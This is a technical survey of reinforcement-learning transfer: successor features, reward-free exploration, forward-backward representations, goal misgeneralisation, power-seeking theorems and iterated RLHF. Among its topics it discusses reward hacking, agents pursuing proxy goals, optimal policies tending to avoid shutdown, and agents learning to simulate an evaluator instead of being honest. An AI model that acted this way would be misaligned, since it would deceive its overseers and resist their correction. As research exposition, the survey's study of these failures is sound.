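A table with an entry for every pair of states is impractical in a large environment. In *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016) instead describe each step with a short list of numbers φ, called features. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of the features, r = φ · w. The successor features ψ(s, a) are the discounted totals of each feature that the agent can expect after taking action a in state s and then following its policy. Applying the same weights to these totals gives the action's value, Q(s, a) = ψ(s, a) · w. In one example, a factory's production line is stable while the prices of its goods vary. The features count the goods, and w changes with the prices.

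A small example shows both the benefit and the main limit. An agent starts at a junction and acts twice. West leads to a room where it can take a crate of apples or a crate of pears. East leads only to a mixed crate, which counts as 0.6 of each. The fruit comes one step after the choice at the junction, so with γ = 0.9 a full crate counts as 0.9 at the junction. Suppose the agent learned its policy when only apples gave reward, so it goes West and takes the apples.

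| Action at the junction | Expected apples | Expected pears | Value if only apples pay | Value if only pears pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| East | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

When the designer changes the weights so that only pears give reward, the agent can switch to East without further training. But the best plan is to go West and take the pears, which is worth 0.9. The stored features give West a value of 0 because they were learned under a policy that takes the apples there. Successor features describe the future under one policy, so applying new weights gives the value of that policy under the new reward, not the value of the new optimal policy.

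### Combining old policies

Barreto and colleagues reduce this problem by storing several policies. In each state, the agent uses the current weights to estimate the value of every action under every stored policy, then takes the action with the highest value. They call this generalised policy improvement.

Suppose the agent also stores a policy that it learned when only pears gave a reward. With that reward, West is worth 0.9 under this policy, so the agent goes West and takes the pears. If each fruit gives a reward of 0.5, West is worth 0.45 under either stored policy and East is worth 0.54. The agent therefore goes East, which is optimal, although neither stored policy does so.

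The guarantee covers approximate values too. If every stored value is within ε of the truth, the combined policy π satisfies

Q^π(s, a) ≥ max_i Q^{π_i}(s, a) − 2ε/(1 − γ)

If the value estimates are exact, the policy produced by generalized policy improvement does at least as well as the best stored policy from every state. With γ = 0.9 and value errors of at most 0.01, its expected return is at most 0.2 below that of the best stored policy.

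A second theorem by Barreto and colleagues limits how much worse the combined policy can be than the optimal one. The loss is at most 2/(1 − γ) times the sum of ε and a term proportional to the distance between the new weights and the nearest weights for which the agent has a policy. This bound can be very loose. When each fruit gives a reward of 0.5, the nearest stored weights are about 0.71 away, so the bound allows a loss of about 14, but the agent can earn at most 0.54. The bound is informative only for reward functions close to those the agent has already learned.

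In the main experiment, an agent crossed four rooms, collecting some objects and avoiding others. The rewards for three classes of object changed every 20,000 steps, 250 times in all. The agent stored its successor features at each change. Its average return was more than double that of a method that reused old policies without successor features, which earned about double what ordinary Q-learning did. In a second test, a simulated robot arm trained on four targets also improved at reaching eight others. In that test, the designers had supplied the distances to all 12 targets as features.

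The features determine which rewards the agent can respond to. Suppose the designer starts rewarding the agent for recharging its battery at the junction. Recharging yields no fruit, so the agent computes its value as 0 whatever the weights for apples and pears. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018) extends the guarantees to rewards that are not weighted sums of the features. These guarantees limit the loss, but the agent still has no way to represent what the features leave out.

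### Telling it apart from planning

A planner also adapts to a new reward. It stores a model of single transitions and works out the consequences of its actions when it has to choose, which takes more computation than multiplying by M. Researchers can distinguish a planner from an agent that uses M by changing something late in a path, letting the agent experience only that part, and then returning it to the start.

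| What the agent stores | A reward changes on a familiar path | The transitions change | A reward appears where the agent rarely went |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action values | Does not adapt | Does not adapt | Does not adapt |
| Successor representation | Adapts | Does not adapt | Does not adapt |
| Model of single transitions | Adapts | Adapts | Adapts |

The successor representation fails when the transitions change because its matrix M adds up expected discounted state visits over many steps, so the entries for the starting state still reflect the old route.

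*The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* (Musial, Hall-McMaster and colleagues, 2026) reports an online version of this test with 520 people. Participants learned which of four paths through a ten-state environment paid best. They then had nine trials that started partway along the paths, after a change to the rewards or transitions, before choosing again from the start. In a group of 130 low-risk drinkers searching a virtual apartment for cash, the odds of switching to the new best path were about 1,200 times as high after a change of reward as after a change of transitions. After the transitions changed, participants switched no more often than in a control condition in which the best path stayed the same.

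This pattern rules out simple value learning and standard planning, but it does not quite match the successor representation either. Participants adapted just as well when the new reward was somewhere they had rarely gone. A successor representation based on their own choices should have failed there, for the same reason that the apple policy undervalued West. Musial and colleagues think the most likely explanation is a representation that assumes random choices, and so gives every place some weight, combined with some ordinary value learning. They can't rule out a planner that learns about rewards faster than about transitions. In a virtual bar, both high-risk and low-risk drinkers seemed to rely more on ordinary value learning.

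### Exploring before there is a reward

A planner needs accurate transition probabilities, including for places that the current reward gives it no reason to visit. Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, ask how much data an agent must collect so that it can later plan for any reward. Their method has four steps:

1. For each state and each step of the episode, set a temporary reward of 1 for being there at that step, and use an existing RL algorithm to learn policies that get there often.
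2. Run these policies at random and record the transitions.
3. Estimate the transition probabilities from the records.
4. When a reward function arrives, plan with it and the estimated transitions.

The first three steps happen only once. The agent does not need to learn about states it can hardly ever reach, because they barely affect any policy's return.

With S states, A actions and episodes of H steps, reward-free exploration needs on the order of H⁵S²A/ε² episodes to come within ε of the optimum, leaving out logarithms and a smaller term. Any method needs at least order H²S²A/ε². Learning a single reward known in advance takes order H²SA/ε². If we ignore the difference in how the bounds depend on H, preparing for every reward takes about S times as many episodes as learning one, so with 100 states it takes about as many as learning 100 rewards separately.

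The guarantee also holds when each new reward depends on what happened under earlier ones, as when designers adjust a reward by trial and error. The static regret guarantees for online MDPs exclude rewards that react to the agent, because the agent in that setting has to act before it sees the reward, whereas here it sees the whole reward function before it plans. The result applies to MDPs with a modest number of states and unchanging transitions.

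### One network for many rewards

Planning afresh for every reward can be slow. Zero-shot RL aims to avoid this by training an agent that can act well on a new reward without further training or planning. Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, do so with two networks, a forward one F and a backward one B. Each gives a list of d numbers as its output, and a list z of the same length selects a policy:

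1. Before any reward is available, define π_z as the policy that takes the action with the highest F(s, a, z) · z.
2. For many random values of z, train the networks so that F(s, a, z) · B(s′, a′) approximates how often π_z, starting with action a in state s, will later take action a′ in state s′, relative to how common that pair is in the data.
3. When a reward r arrives, compute z_r, the average of r(s, a) · B(s, a) over the data.
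4. Act according to π_{z_r}.

This works because F(s, a, z_r) · z_r sums the expected visits multiplied by their rewards, which gives the value of action a under π_{z_r}. By definition, the policy takes the action with the highest such value, and a policy that always takes the best action according to its own values is optimal. The pear problem does not arise, because each reward has its own policy and F describes the future under that policy.

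The optimality proof assumes perfect training. If the average error in the product of F and B is at most ε, the policy's return falls short of optimal by at most 3ε/(1 − γ) times the largest absolute reward, which is 30ε times that reward when γ = 0.9. In experiments, the method matched agents trained specifically to reach goals in the game Ms. Pacman and with a simulated robot arm. It could also go to a target while avoiding forbidden places, or go to the nearer of two targets, without training on those tasks.

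A small d loses information about the reward. Touati and Ollivier note that the agent treats any reward uncorrelated with B as zero. In one maze, an agent with d = 25 often stopped next to its goal because the representation blurred nearby squares together. A d of about 100 was enough for navigating Ms. Pacman from screen images.

Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026), in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, prove that an exact representation requires d to be at least the number of state–action pairs. For any smaller d, some rewards make the predicted optimal values wrong by an arbitrarily large amount. In a continuous environment, d would have to be infinite. They also find that training may not converge, because F and the policies depend on each other. Even in a three-state environment, the method had noticeable errors after 100,000 training steps.

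Their alternative, one-step FB, learns the future visits of only the policy that collected the data. Given a new reward, it produces a policy that is one step of policy improvement beyond that one. In the three-state environment, it reached its own, easier target with errors about 100,000 times smaller than the original method's. Over ten simulated control domains, it scored 24% higher than the original method on average, but the results varied widely. The table shows five of the domains, and scores are not comparable between rows.

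| Domain | Original method | One-step version | Best of five other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot | 246 | 645 | 546 |
| Cheetah | 271 | 378 | 187 |
| Two-legged walker | 400 | 379 | 619 |
| Robot in a large maze | 25 | 30 | 34 |
| Moving a single cube | 2 | 3 | 30 |

Zheng and colleagues suggest that the one-step version struggles in tasks like the last two because the reward is zero almost everywhere, so z_r depends on very few places.

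Like other offline learners, these methods are limited by their data. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that earlier forward-backward methods did worse when trained on small datasets with little variety. *Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns of errors about actions outside the dataset. *Epistemically-guided forward-backward exploration* (2025) addresses the lack of coverage by training several forward networks and using their disagreement to decide where to collect more data.

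Some goals still cannot be achieved even with good data. *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2026) shows that the original method may fail to recover an optimal policy that chooses evenly between actions. An agent needs such a policy to spend equal time in two rooms, for example.

### Agents that can reach many goals

These methods build in knowledge of the environment. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have this knowledge, however it was trained. The term "world model" is loosely defined, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) points out. Richens and colleagues use it to mean an approximation of the environment's transition probabilities.

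The theorem assumes a finite environment with at least two actions, in which the agent sees the full state, can get from any state to any other, and faces unchanging transitions. The agent is a deterministic policy that takes a goal as input. A goal can be a sequence of up to n subgoals, or a choice between several such sequences. For every goal of this kind, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Then anyone who can query the policy can estimate each transition probability P with an error of at most

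√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The proof works by giving the agent either-or goals. Suppose a door opens with an unknown probability each time a robot pushes it. We offer the robot two goals, either that the door opens at most k times in 50 pushes or that it opens more than k times, and see which one it pursues. A good agent chooses the more likely goal. If its choice switches when k is about 35, the door must open about 70% of the time.

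With P = 0.7, n = 51 and a perfect agent, the bound is about 0.09. If the agent succeeds half as often as the best possible agent, the bound rises to 0.13. The bound is much weaker for rare events. For a transition with a probability of 0.001, the error can be about six times the probability, so the agent may know almost nothing about that transition.

Agents that pursue only immediate outcomes are an exception. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be optimal for every goal about the next state without its policy revealing anything about the transition probabilities. They tested their method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Its estimates became more accurate as the agents managed longer goals, even though every agent violated the theorem's assumption by failing completely at some goals.

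The theorem shows that the policy contains this information, but not that the agent uses it to plan. It also covers only policies that receive the goal as input, which excludes a policy trained on reward 1 and then on reward 2 with nothing in its input to show which applies. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that a policy will learn a world model from reward drift alone.

### Supplying the reward separately

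In a forward-backward agent, the reward enters only through the task vector z. A designer can change the agent's behaviour immediately by replacing z, without updating either network, whereas an adaptive policy has to infer the change from past rewards. The same parameters can serve opposite rewards, so any statement about what a forward-backward agent pursues has to specify z.

The separation depends on how the agent was trained. An extra input does not guarantee it, as the goblins in ChatGPT showed. Touati and Ollivier train with many random values of z, so the networks have to produce different behaviour for different rewards. A network could also keep a goal that had earned reward under every past reward function, along with what it knew about its environment.

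A representation that does not encode a reward can still suit some rewards better than others. An agent with features for apples and pears can adapt to any weighting of the two fruits, but not to a reward for recharging. The forward-backward method similarly blurs or ignores some rewards when its representation dimension d is small. Data collected under an old reward also limits these representations, as it limits a relabelled replay buffer, so a new reward may need new data as well as a new z.

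## Proxies that pay under every reward

Changing the reward function corrects a policy only where the new function gives less reward for what the policy already does. A goal that gets high reward under both the old and new functions is a proxy for reward, and a policy can keep it through any number of changes and still pursue it where it gets no reward.

### Telling a proxy from an average

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) defines a proxy goal as a reward function whose optimal behaviour is much the same as the true goal's in most training situations but very different in some new ones. In the paper's example, a mouse searches mazes for cheese that usually lies in the top-left corner, so "go to the corner" and "go to the cheese" require the same moves in nearly every maze. A situation is non-distinguishing if every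 policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal, so training in such situations never discourages the proxy. A situation is C-distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy falls more than C short of the best return for the true goal.

When the reward changes, we can apply this definition to each reward function separately. Middle in the three-action example is then a poor proxy, because it yields 0.6 under each reward while the best action yields 1. But Middle has the highest average reward, so it is still the best choice for a policy that has no information about which reward is active. A proxy can therefore persist through training if its average reward matches the best available.

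A policy that always chooses Middle may be averaging or proxy-driven. An averaging policy chooses Middle for its average reward and would switch if another action had a higher average. A proxy-driven policy pursues some feature that Middle happened to have in training, and continues to do so when that feature is no longer rewarded.

We can separate them with a test. Suppose each episode begins with a menu that lists, in random order, the reward for each action under each reward function, but not which function is active. During training, Middle is always green. We then freeze the policy, so that it cannot learn during the test, and show it two new menus.

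| Menu | Policy that maximises average payout | Policy that picks green | Policy that picks a payout equal under both rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | Middle | Middle | Middle |
| Left is green instead | Middle | Left | Middle |
| Middle pays 0.4 under both and is still green | Left or Right | Middle | Middle |

### Coins, keys and walls

Networks can learn proxies even when the reward is correct and never changes. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game whose only reward is 10 for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agents still dodged enemies and obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end. This is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new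 situation but uses them for the wrong goal.

A success rate can hide the problem, because the coin often lies in the agent's path. In *CoinRun* (2023), such an agent got the coin in 59.1% of levels with a randomly placed coin, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that the trained agent was just better at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends.

Several proxies can fit the same behaviour. Each CoinRun level ends in a wall, so the agent might have learned to move right or to reach the wall. Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, and the agent went through it all 114 times it got there. But the critic, which estimates values, gave its highest values just before the wall. The policy and the critic had learned different proxies from the same reward.

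In another game, agents earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agents went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless. Unlike the coin's position, keys had been needed to earn reward during training.

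More varied training can help. Placing the coin at random in only 2% of training levels greatly improved the CoinRun agents. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that training with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level was enough for an agent to find them anywhere in the level. However, Langosco and colleagues found that agents trained in a maze with the cheese near the upper right corner kept using location as a guide until the cheese could appear in quite a large area.

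Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that training may not eliminate a proxy goal if situations that distinguish it from the intended goal are rare. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and training stops once the policy's average return is within ε of the best possible. If the share of situations that distinguish the two goals is at most ε, some policy that meets this standard still pursues the proxy in every situation. For example, if the cheese is away from its usual place in 1% of mazes, a policy that ignores it there loses at most 0.01 in average return. Training can therefore end with such a policy, though the theorem doesn't show that it will.

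The same thing can happen in language models. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026), the correct option in the training questions was always A, and the trained model chose answers by their position. The effect carried over to kinds of data it had not been trained on.

### Two goals in sequence

The reward functions in those experiments stayed fixed. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents for 3 million steps to reach one object in a maze, such as a black cross. They trained most of the agents for another 3 million steps to reach a different object. They then tested each agent in mazes with two objects, 276 pairs in all, and recorded which object it reached first.

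The agents' choices were fairly consistent. The researchers gave each object a single score, fitted to the agents' choices between some pairs of objects. These scores predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the other pairs. Preferences from the first stage persisted after the second, even for features that the second goal lacked. Agents whose goals had covered more features pursued more kinds of objects.

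The results for shared features come closest to testing a proxy that is rewarded under every reward function. If an agent learns to reach a black cross and then a red cross, the cross shape earns reward in both stages. Training in the second stage strengthened preferences for such shared features, and agents valued the new feature, here the colour red, much less than they would have otherwise. Reversing the order of the stages could change an agent's final preferences considerably.

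These findings come from small networks in simple mazes. The agents in this analysis trained with only one object in the maze, so a leftover preference for the old object never reduced their reward. In the two-arm reversal, by contrast, every pull of the old arm gave no reward.

We can't easily predict which feature will become the proxy. Brown and Young's agents mostly relied on shape, but in an experiment by Langosco and colleagues, agents that had trained on a yellow line preferred a yellow gem to a red line 89% of the time.

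### When a proxy is the better reward

A proxy can sometimes train an agent better than the designer's own measure of success. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, call that measure fitness, by analogy with evolution, and separate it from the reward that the agent learns from. For a given learning agent and a range of environments, the optimal reward function is

r* = argmax_r E[ F(h) ]

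Here h is the history that results when the agent learns from reward r in a randomly drawn environment, and F(h) is the fitness of that history. The designer could use fitness as the reward, so the optimal reward does at least as well as fitness and may do better.

They tested this on a grid with food in one corner and water in another. Fitness rose by one for each step on which the agent was not hungry. Drinking added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. They tried 3,240 reward functions over lifetimes of 75,000 steps, and this one was the best:

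| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The agents were hungry nearly all the time, so the important part of the reward was the extra penalty of 0.04 for also being thirsty. Every reward function that outperformed the best fitness-only reward penalised thirst, but some made avoiding thirst so rewarding that the agents did not eat often enough. The best reward included the need for water because it was the same in every environment, but each agent had to learn where food and water were because their locations varied.

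In a second experiment, food appeared in boxes, but only in the second half of the agent's life. The best reward slightly favoured having a box half open, so agents learned to open boxes before any food appeared and could eat it as soon as it did. Singh, Lewis and colleagues later concluded in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* that there is no sharp line between rewards for success and rewards for activities such as play, and that these rewards differ only in how directly they are linked to success.

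Proxies help here because the agents are limited. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) simulated a bird that could see a worm only from the same square but planned as if it could see everything relevant.

| Agent | Worms per 10,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Reward only for eating worms | 0.09 |
| Random actions | 60 |
| Best internal reward | 745 |
| Agent that tracks where the worm could be | 1,153 |

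The best internal reward gave most weight to actions the bird had not taken recently, which made it search systematically. In a related experiment, the bird could see the worm but plan only a few steps ahead. An internal reward stopped helping once the bird could plan eight steps ahead, enough to reach any worm. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an unlimited agent never needs a reward different from the designer's.

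The best internal reward can also prepare an agent for a change in the real one. In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (2019), Zheng, Oh and colleagues trained a recurrent network to produce rewards for new agents, with the aim of maximising the total real reward over each agent's lifetime. In one task, object A gave a reward of 1 and object C gave −1, or the reverse, and the two values swapped every 250 episodes. The network learned to penalise the agent for choosing the better object a few episodes before each swap. This made the agent's choices more random, and it recovered faster after the swap than agents trained on the real reward. The learned reward depended on a regular schedule and on the network having access to the agent's whole history.

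In these studies, researchers or an outer training process chose the reward. The results show that pursuing a proxy can earn reward, but not that ordinary training will produce a policy that pursues one. *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* (Bailey, 2025) lets simulated creatures revise their own rewards. Each creature inherits reward weights from its mother, updates them through its own experience, and passes on the updated version. The population gave up a behaviour that its initial reward favoured but that threatened its survival, so a proxy need not be permanent if the reward can adapt.

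### Keeping options open

Some behaviour earns high reward under many reward functions because of how the environment is connected. Suppose an agent can go left to a single room or right to a hall with two rooms, and it stays in whichever room it picks. If the rooms have three different rewards, there are six ways to assign them. Going left is best only in the two cases where the left-hand room has the highest reward, and going right is best in the other four.

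*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) generalises this. It compares a reward function with all its rearrangements, which assign the same rewards to different states. An action is optimal for "most" reward functions if at least as many rearrangements favour it as favour the alternative. The paper proves that this holds for an action that keeps more options open, provided that those options include a matching copy of the alternative's options. It defines power as the best result an agent can achieve, averaged over many reward functions and adjusted for the starting state and the discount. If each room's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the power is 1/2 with one room to choose from and 2/3 with two. An agent that has been shut down has no options left, so policies that maximise long-run average reward tend to avoid shutdown.

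These options help only if the agent can choose a room after it learns something about the reward. If the six assignments are equally likely and the policy never sees which one is active, all three rooms have the same average reward, and going right has no advantage. But if a developer retrains the policy after each change, going right is optimal in about two-thirds of the training phases, while any particular room is optimal in only a third.

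Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) deliberately reward an agent for keeping options open in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*. After its current task, the agent may get a second, unknown task in the same environment. Its extra reward is the average of γᴺ over possible goals, where N is the number of steps needed to reach the goal. If the agent breaks a vase, it loses the reward for every future task that involves the vase.

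The researchers tested this in small grid worlds. In one, a vase stood on the shortest path. In another, the agent had to move a box and could get it permanently stuck in a corner. In a third, a conveyor belt carried a dish of sushi to a person, and the agent could interfere by taking it off the belt. The table shows the average number of unwanted events per episode.

| Extra reward | Vase broken | Box stuck | Sushi taken |
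|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| For being able to return to the start | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| For future tasks | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| For future tasks still possible if the agent had done nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The third agent took the sushi because no future task could use a dish that the person had eaten. The paper uses a simple example to show how strong this incentive can be. Suppose the default action leads irreversibly from one state to another. With γ = 0.99, the agent prefers to stay in the first state unless a future task is more than 100 times as likely to require the second. The fix in the last row works exactly in deterministic environments. When a neural network estimated the extra reward, the agent still broke the vase in about 12% of episodes and interfered with the sushi in about 5%.

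In that work, the designers rewarded the agent for being ready for a future task, whereas iterated RLHF does not reward a policy for this.

Turner and colleagues prove their theorems for optimal policies in finite environments where the agent sees the full state. They expect the main conclusions to hold more widely but do not prove it. They also count all rearrangements of a reward function equally, although designers choose rewards with a purpose. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) argues, under further assumptions, that the reward functions for which an agent's training behaviour is optimal still tend to favour avoiding shutdown in new situations. It does not show that a trained network acts optimally for any reward function.

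Philosophers have also questioned how much the theorems show. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) objects that the theorems assume an agent that maximises a discounted sum of rewards or was trained by maximising one, but it sees some truth in the idea that power is useful for many goals. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that neither the theorems nor the informal arguments support a claim strong enough to show that AI power-seeking is an existential risk.

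### Does varying the reward remove proxies?

The case for varying the reward is that each change may break an accidental correlation. If a coincidence, such as the best action always being green, has an even chance of surviving each change, about one in a thousand such coincidences will remain after ten changes. The CoinRun results support this argument indirectly, because they come from varying the coin's position rather than the reward function.

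The opposing argument is that the remaining proxies are more general. Some correlations follow from how the environment works, so changing the reward does not break them. A thirsty agent needs water however much reward food gives, and opening a chest takes a key whichever chests are rewarded. Over ten reward changes, training repeatedly reinforces these correlations, while coincidental ones disappear. Brown and Young's shared features strengthened similarly over just two stages.

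Both effects can occur in the same run. Whether training discourages a particular proxy depends on how often pursuing it reduces reward. If keys were always scarce, changing which chests give reward would not discourage hoarding keys, but making keys plentiful would.

If the policy can see which reward function is active, training will discourage it from always choosing Middle in the three-action example. If it cannot, a goal that earns moderate reward under every function may be the best available, and more variation in the reward function can make such a goal more attractive.

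Two goals may earn the same reward even when the reward is perfectly accurate. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that an agent trained to optimize the feedback of an evaluator that can make mistakes may learn to simulate the evaluator instead of being honest, even if every evaluation in training was correct. Changing evaluators would discourage the agent from simulating a particular one, but not from seeking a high score from whichever evaluator is in use.

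Designers can search for situations that expose a proxy instead of relying on variation to expose it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues recommend minimax regret, in which an adversary picks the training situations where the policy falls furthest short of the best possible return. If the policy ignores the cheese, the adversary moves it away from the corner. They prove that a policy within ε of the best possible on this objective is also within ε of optimal under any mix of the situations the adversary can choose. In their experiments, methods based on this idea misgeneralised less often than standard training, but did not always find such a policy.

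The guarantee requires a reward that reliably reflects the true goal in the rare situations the adversary finds. Designers who keep revising a reward may not have one that does, and if their reward is wrong in those situations, training on them will push the policy towards the wrong goal.

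## Retrained reward models in RLHF

In repeated RLHF, developers fit a new reward model to comparisons of the current policy's responses before each round of training. How much of the old reward's influence remains depends on what they carry over from one round to the next.

### Why developers retrain the reward model

Repeated RLHF became widely known through work at Anthropic. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) found that their reward models became less reliable at high scores, where they had little data. They used their best policy to write responses for new comparisons, mixed these comparisons with the old ones, trained new reward models on the mixture, and used those models to train a new policy.

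To check that the gain did not come only from having more data, they trained two policies on about 44,000 comparisons each. One set came from early models, and a third of the other came from the repeated process. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the second set. Meta also used repeated rounds for its LLaMA-2 models. *RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) notes that outsiders could not fully inspect either project's data and training details, and sets out a version that others can reproduce.

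Measuring the underlying problem takes a reliable judge, and human judgements are expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced people with a fixed "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used its labels to fit smaller proxy reward models, then trained policies against the proxies. The gold score rose at first, peaked, and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. This is overoptimisation. Their formula for the gold score is

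R(d) = d · (α − β log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the starting one, and α and β are fitted constants. The score peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and is back to its starting value at exp(α/β), which is 2.7 times as far. Larger reward models have a smaller β, so their peak comes later. The size of the policy made little difference, and policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence.

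Gao and colleagues attribute the two constants to different causes. If the proxy is the gold score plus independent noise with the same variance, and both are normally distributed, half of any gain in the proxy score is real. Such noise never makes the gold score fall. They think the fall comes mainly from responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

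Their formula also predicts the effect of retraining. Suppose the policy covers the distance d in k rounds of d/k each, with a new reward model every time. The total is

k · (d/k) · (α − β log(d/k)) = d · (α − β log d + β log k)

so retraining adds βd·log k. A second round adds 0.69βd, a third 0.41βd and a fourth 0.29βd. The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, and Gao and colleagues did not test it.

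*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) found that the formula for these curves also fits methods such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), which train the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) found that, with M comparisons and a permitted KL divergence of K, the best gain a policy can make grows roughly as √min(log M, K). The permitted divergence should therefore grow only with the logarithm of the data. Going from 1,000 comparisons to 4,000 raises √log M by about 10%.

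The law closely fits the results of experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. But the theory assumes that whoever chooses the pairs knows nothing about the rewards. In repeated RLHF, a policy that has already learned from earlier comparisons generates the new pairs, so retraining could help more than the extra data alone would suggest.

### Four rounds with a fixed judge

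Wolf and colleagues directly tested repeated rounds of RLHF. Their policy had 410 million parameters, and the reward models had 70 or 160 million. In each of four rounds, a fixed 7-billion-parameter gold model, used in place of human raters, compared responses to 1,000 instructions, and the policy then trained for 6,000 steps of PPO. Most configurations had eight runs with different random seeds. The table gives the main comparisons.

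| Design choice | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons used to fit the reward model | Newest round only; a fixed-size sample from all rounds; all rounds pooled | Pooling was best, mainly at divergences of 50–200 nats |
| Reward used in training | Newest model; mean or minimum of all models' scores; one model with averaged parameters | Little difference with 70M models; mean and minimum came close to pooling with 160M models |
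| Starting policy | Base policy; last round's policy; a blend of that policy and its own starting point | The base policy was most robust |

In the first round, the gold score turned negative once the policy's divergence from the base policy exceeded about 200 nats (the unit of divergence with natural logarithms). Responses had at most 256 tokens, so at 200 nats the policy typically gave each token at least 2.2 times the probability that the base policy did. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the base kept positive gold scores even at high divergence. Most methods gained little after the third round, and every design still showed some overoptimisation after the fourth.

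Part of the benefit of pooling may come from having enough data. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reward models learned almost nothing from fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Wolf and colleagues had 1,000 per round, so pooling took them past that number, though their models were different and the threshold may not apply. Data volume can't explain all of the improvement, because fitting the reward model to only the newest 1,000 comparisons, which covered the kinds of responses the policy now wrote, also gave much better results than the first round.

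Runs that continued from the last policy overoptimised again in the second round, and their mean gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Runs that sampled comparisons the same way but restarted from the base improved every round. Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to falling entropy, meaning that the policy's responses had become less varied. Such a policy rarely tries the responses that a corrected reward model would score highly. The blend improved steadily on average, but the most overoptimised runs still did not recover.

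### Three carriers of an old reward

An old reward can affect the next round of training through the policy's weights, the reference policy in the KL penalty, or the pooled comparisons.

Developers deliberately pool old comparisons with new ones. If the judge's standard is fixed, the old comparisons remain correct, and they don't contain the old reward model's mistakes because the judge supplied the labels. Bai and colleagues trained a new policy in each round, so the data was the main thing they carried forward.

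Keeping the weights saves computation and lets the policy build on what it has learned. But it also preserves, usually unintentionally, whatever the old reward model wrongly reinforced. Developers compute the KL penalty relative to the latest policy to keep each update small, which also preserves the influence of old rewards as a side effect.

Wolf and colleagues' restarted and continued runs differed in both their starting weights and the reference policy for the penalty. The restarted runs measured the penalty from the base policy, while the continued runs measured it from the policy that began the round. The weights are the more likely cause of the difference in results, because the penalty was very weak (β = 0.0001). At the optimum, a difference of 0.01 in score would change the relative odds of two responses by a factor of e¹⁰⁰, which leaves the reference almost no influence.

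*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) helps to explain why restarting works. It proves that wrong scores hardly affect training if they apply only to responses that the starting policy is very unlikely to write. A response that exploits a flaw may be very rare under the base policy but common under a policy that has trained on the flaw, so an error that is harmless to the base policy can damage the trained one. Errors can even help when the starting policy writes a mediocre response more often than the best one, because scoring the mediocre response too low keeps the policy from settling on it. The proofs assume one prompt, exact gradients and a simple form of policy.

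### Fixed and moving references

With stronger penalties, the choice of reference matters a great deal. A fixed reference leaves only the latest reward model in the optimum, while a moving one adds up all of them, and this determines what happens to the errors of earlier reward models. Write the reward model of round j as R_j = R* + e_j, where R* is the judge's fixed standard and e_j is that model's error. With the base policy π₀ as the fixed reference, the optimum after k rounds is

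π_k(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp( [R*(y) + e_k(y)] / β )

With the previous policy as a moving reference, as in *COPR* (2024), a method for learning new preferences in sequence, the optimum is

π_k(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp( [k·R*(y) + e₁(y) + … + e_k(y)] / β )

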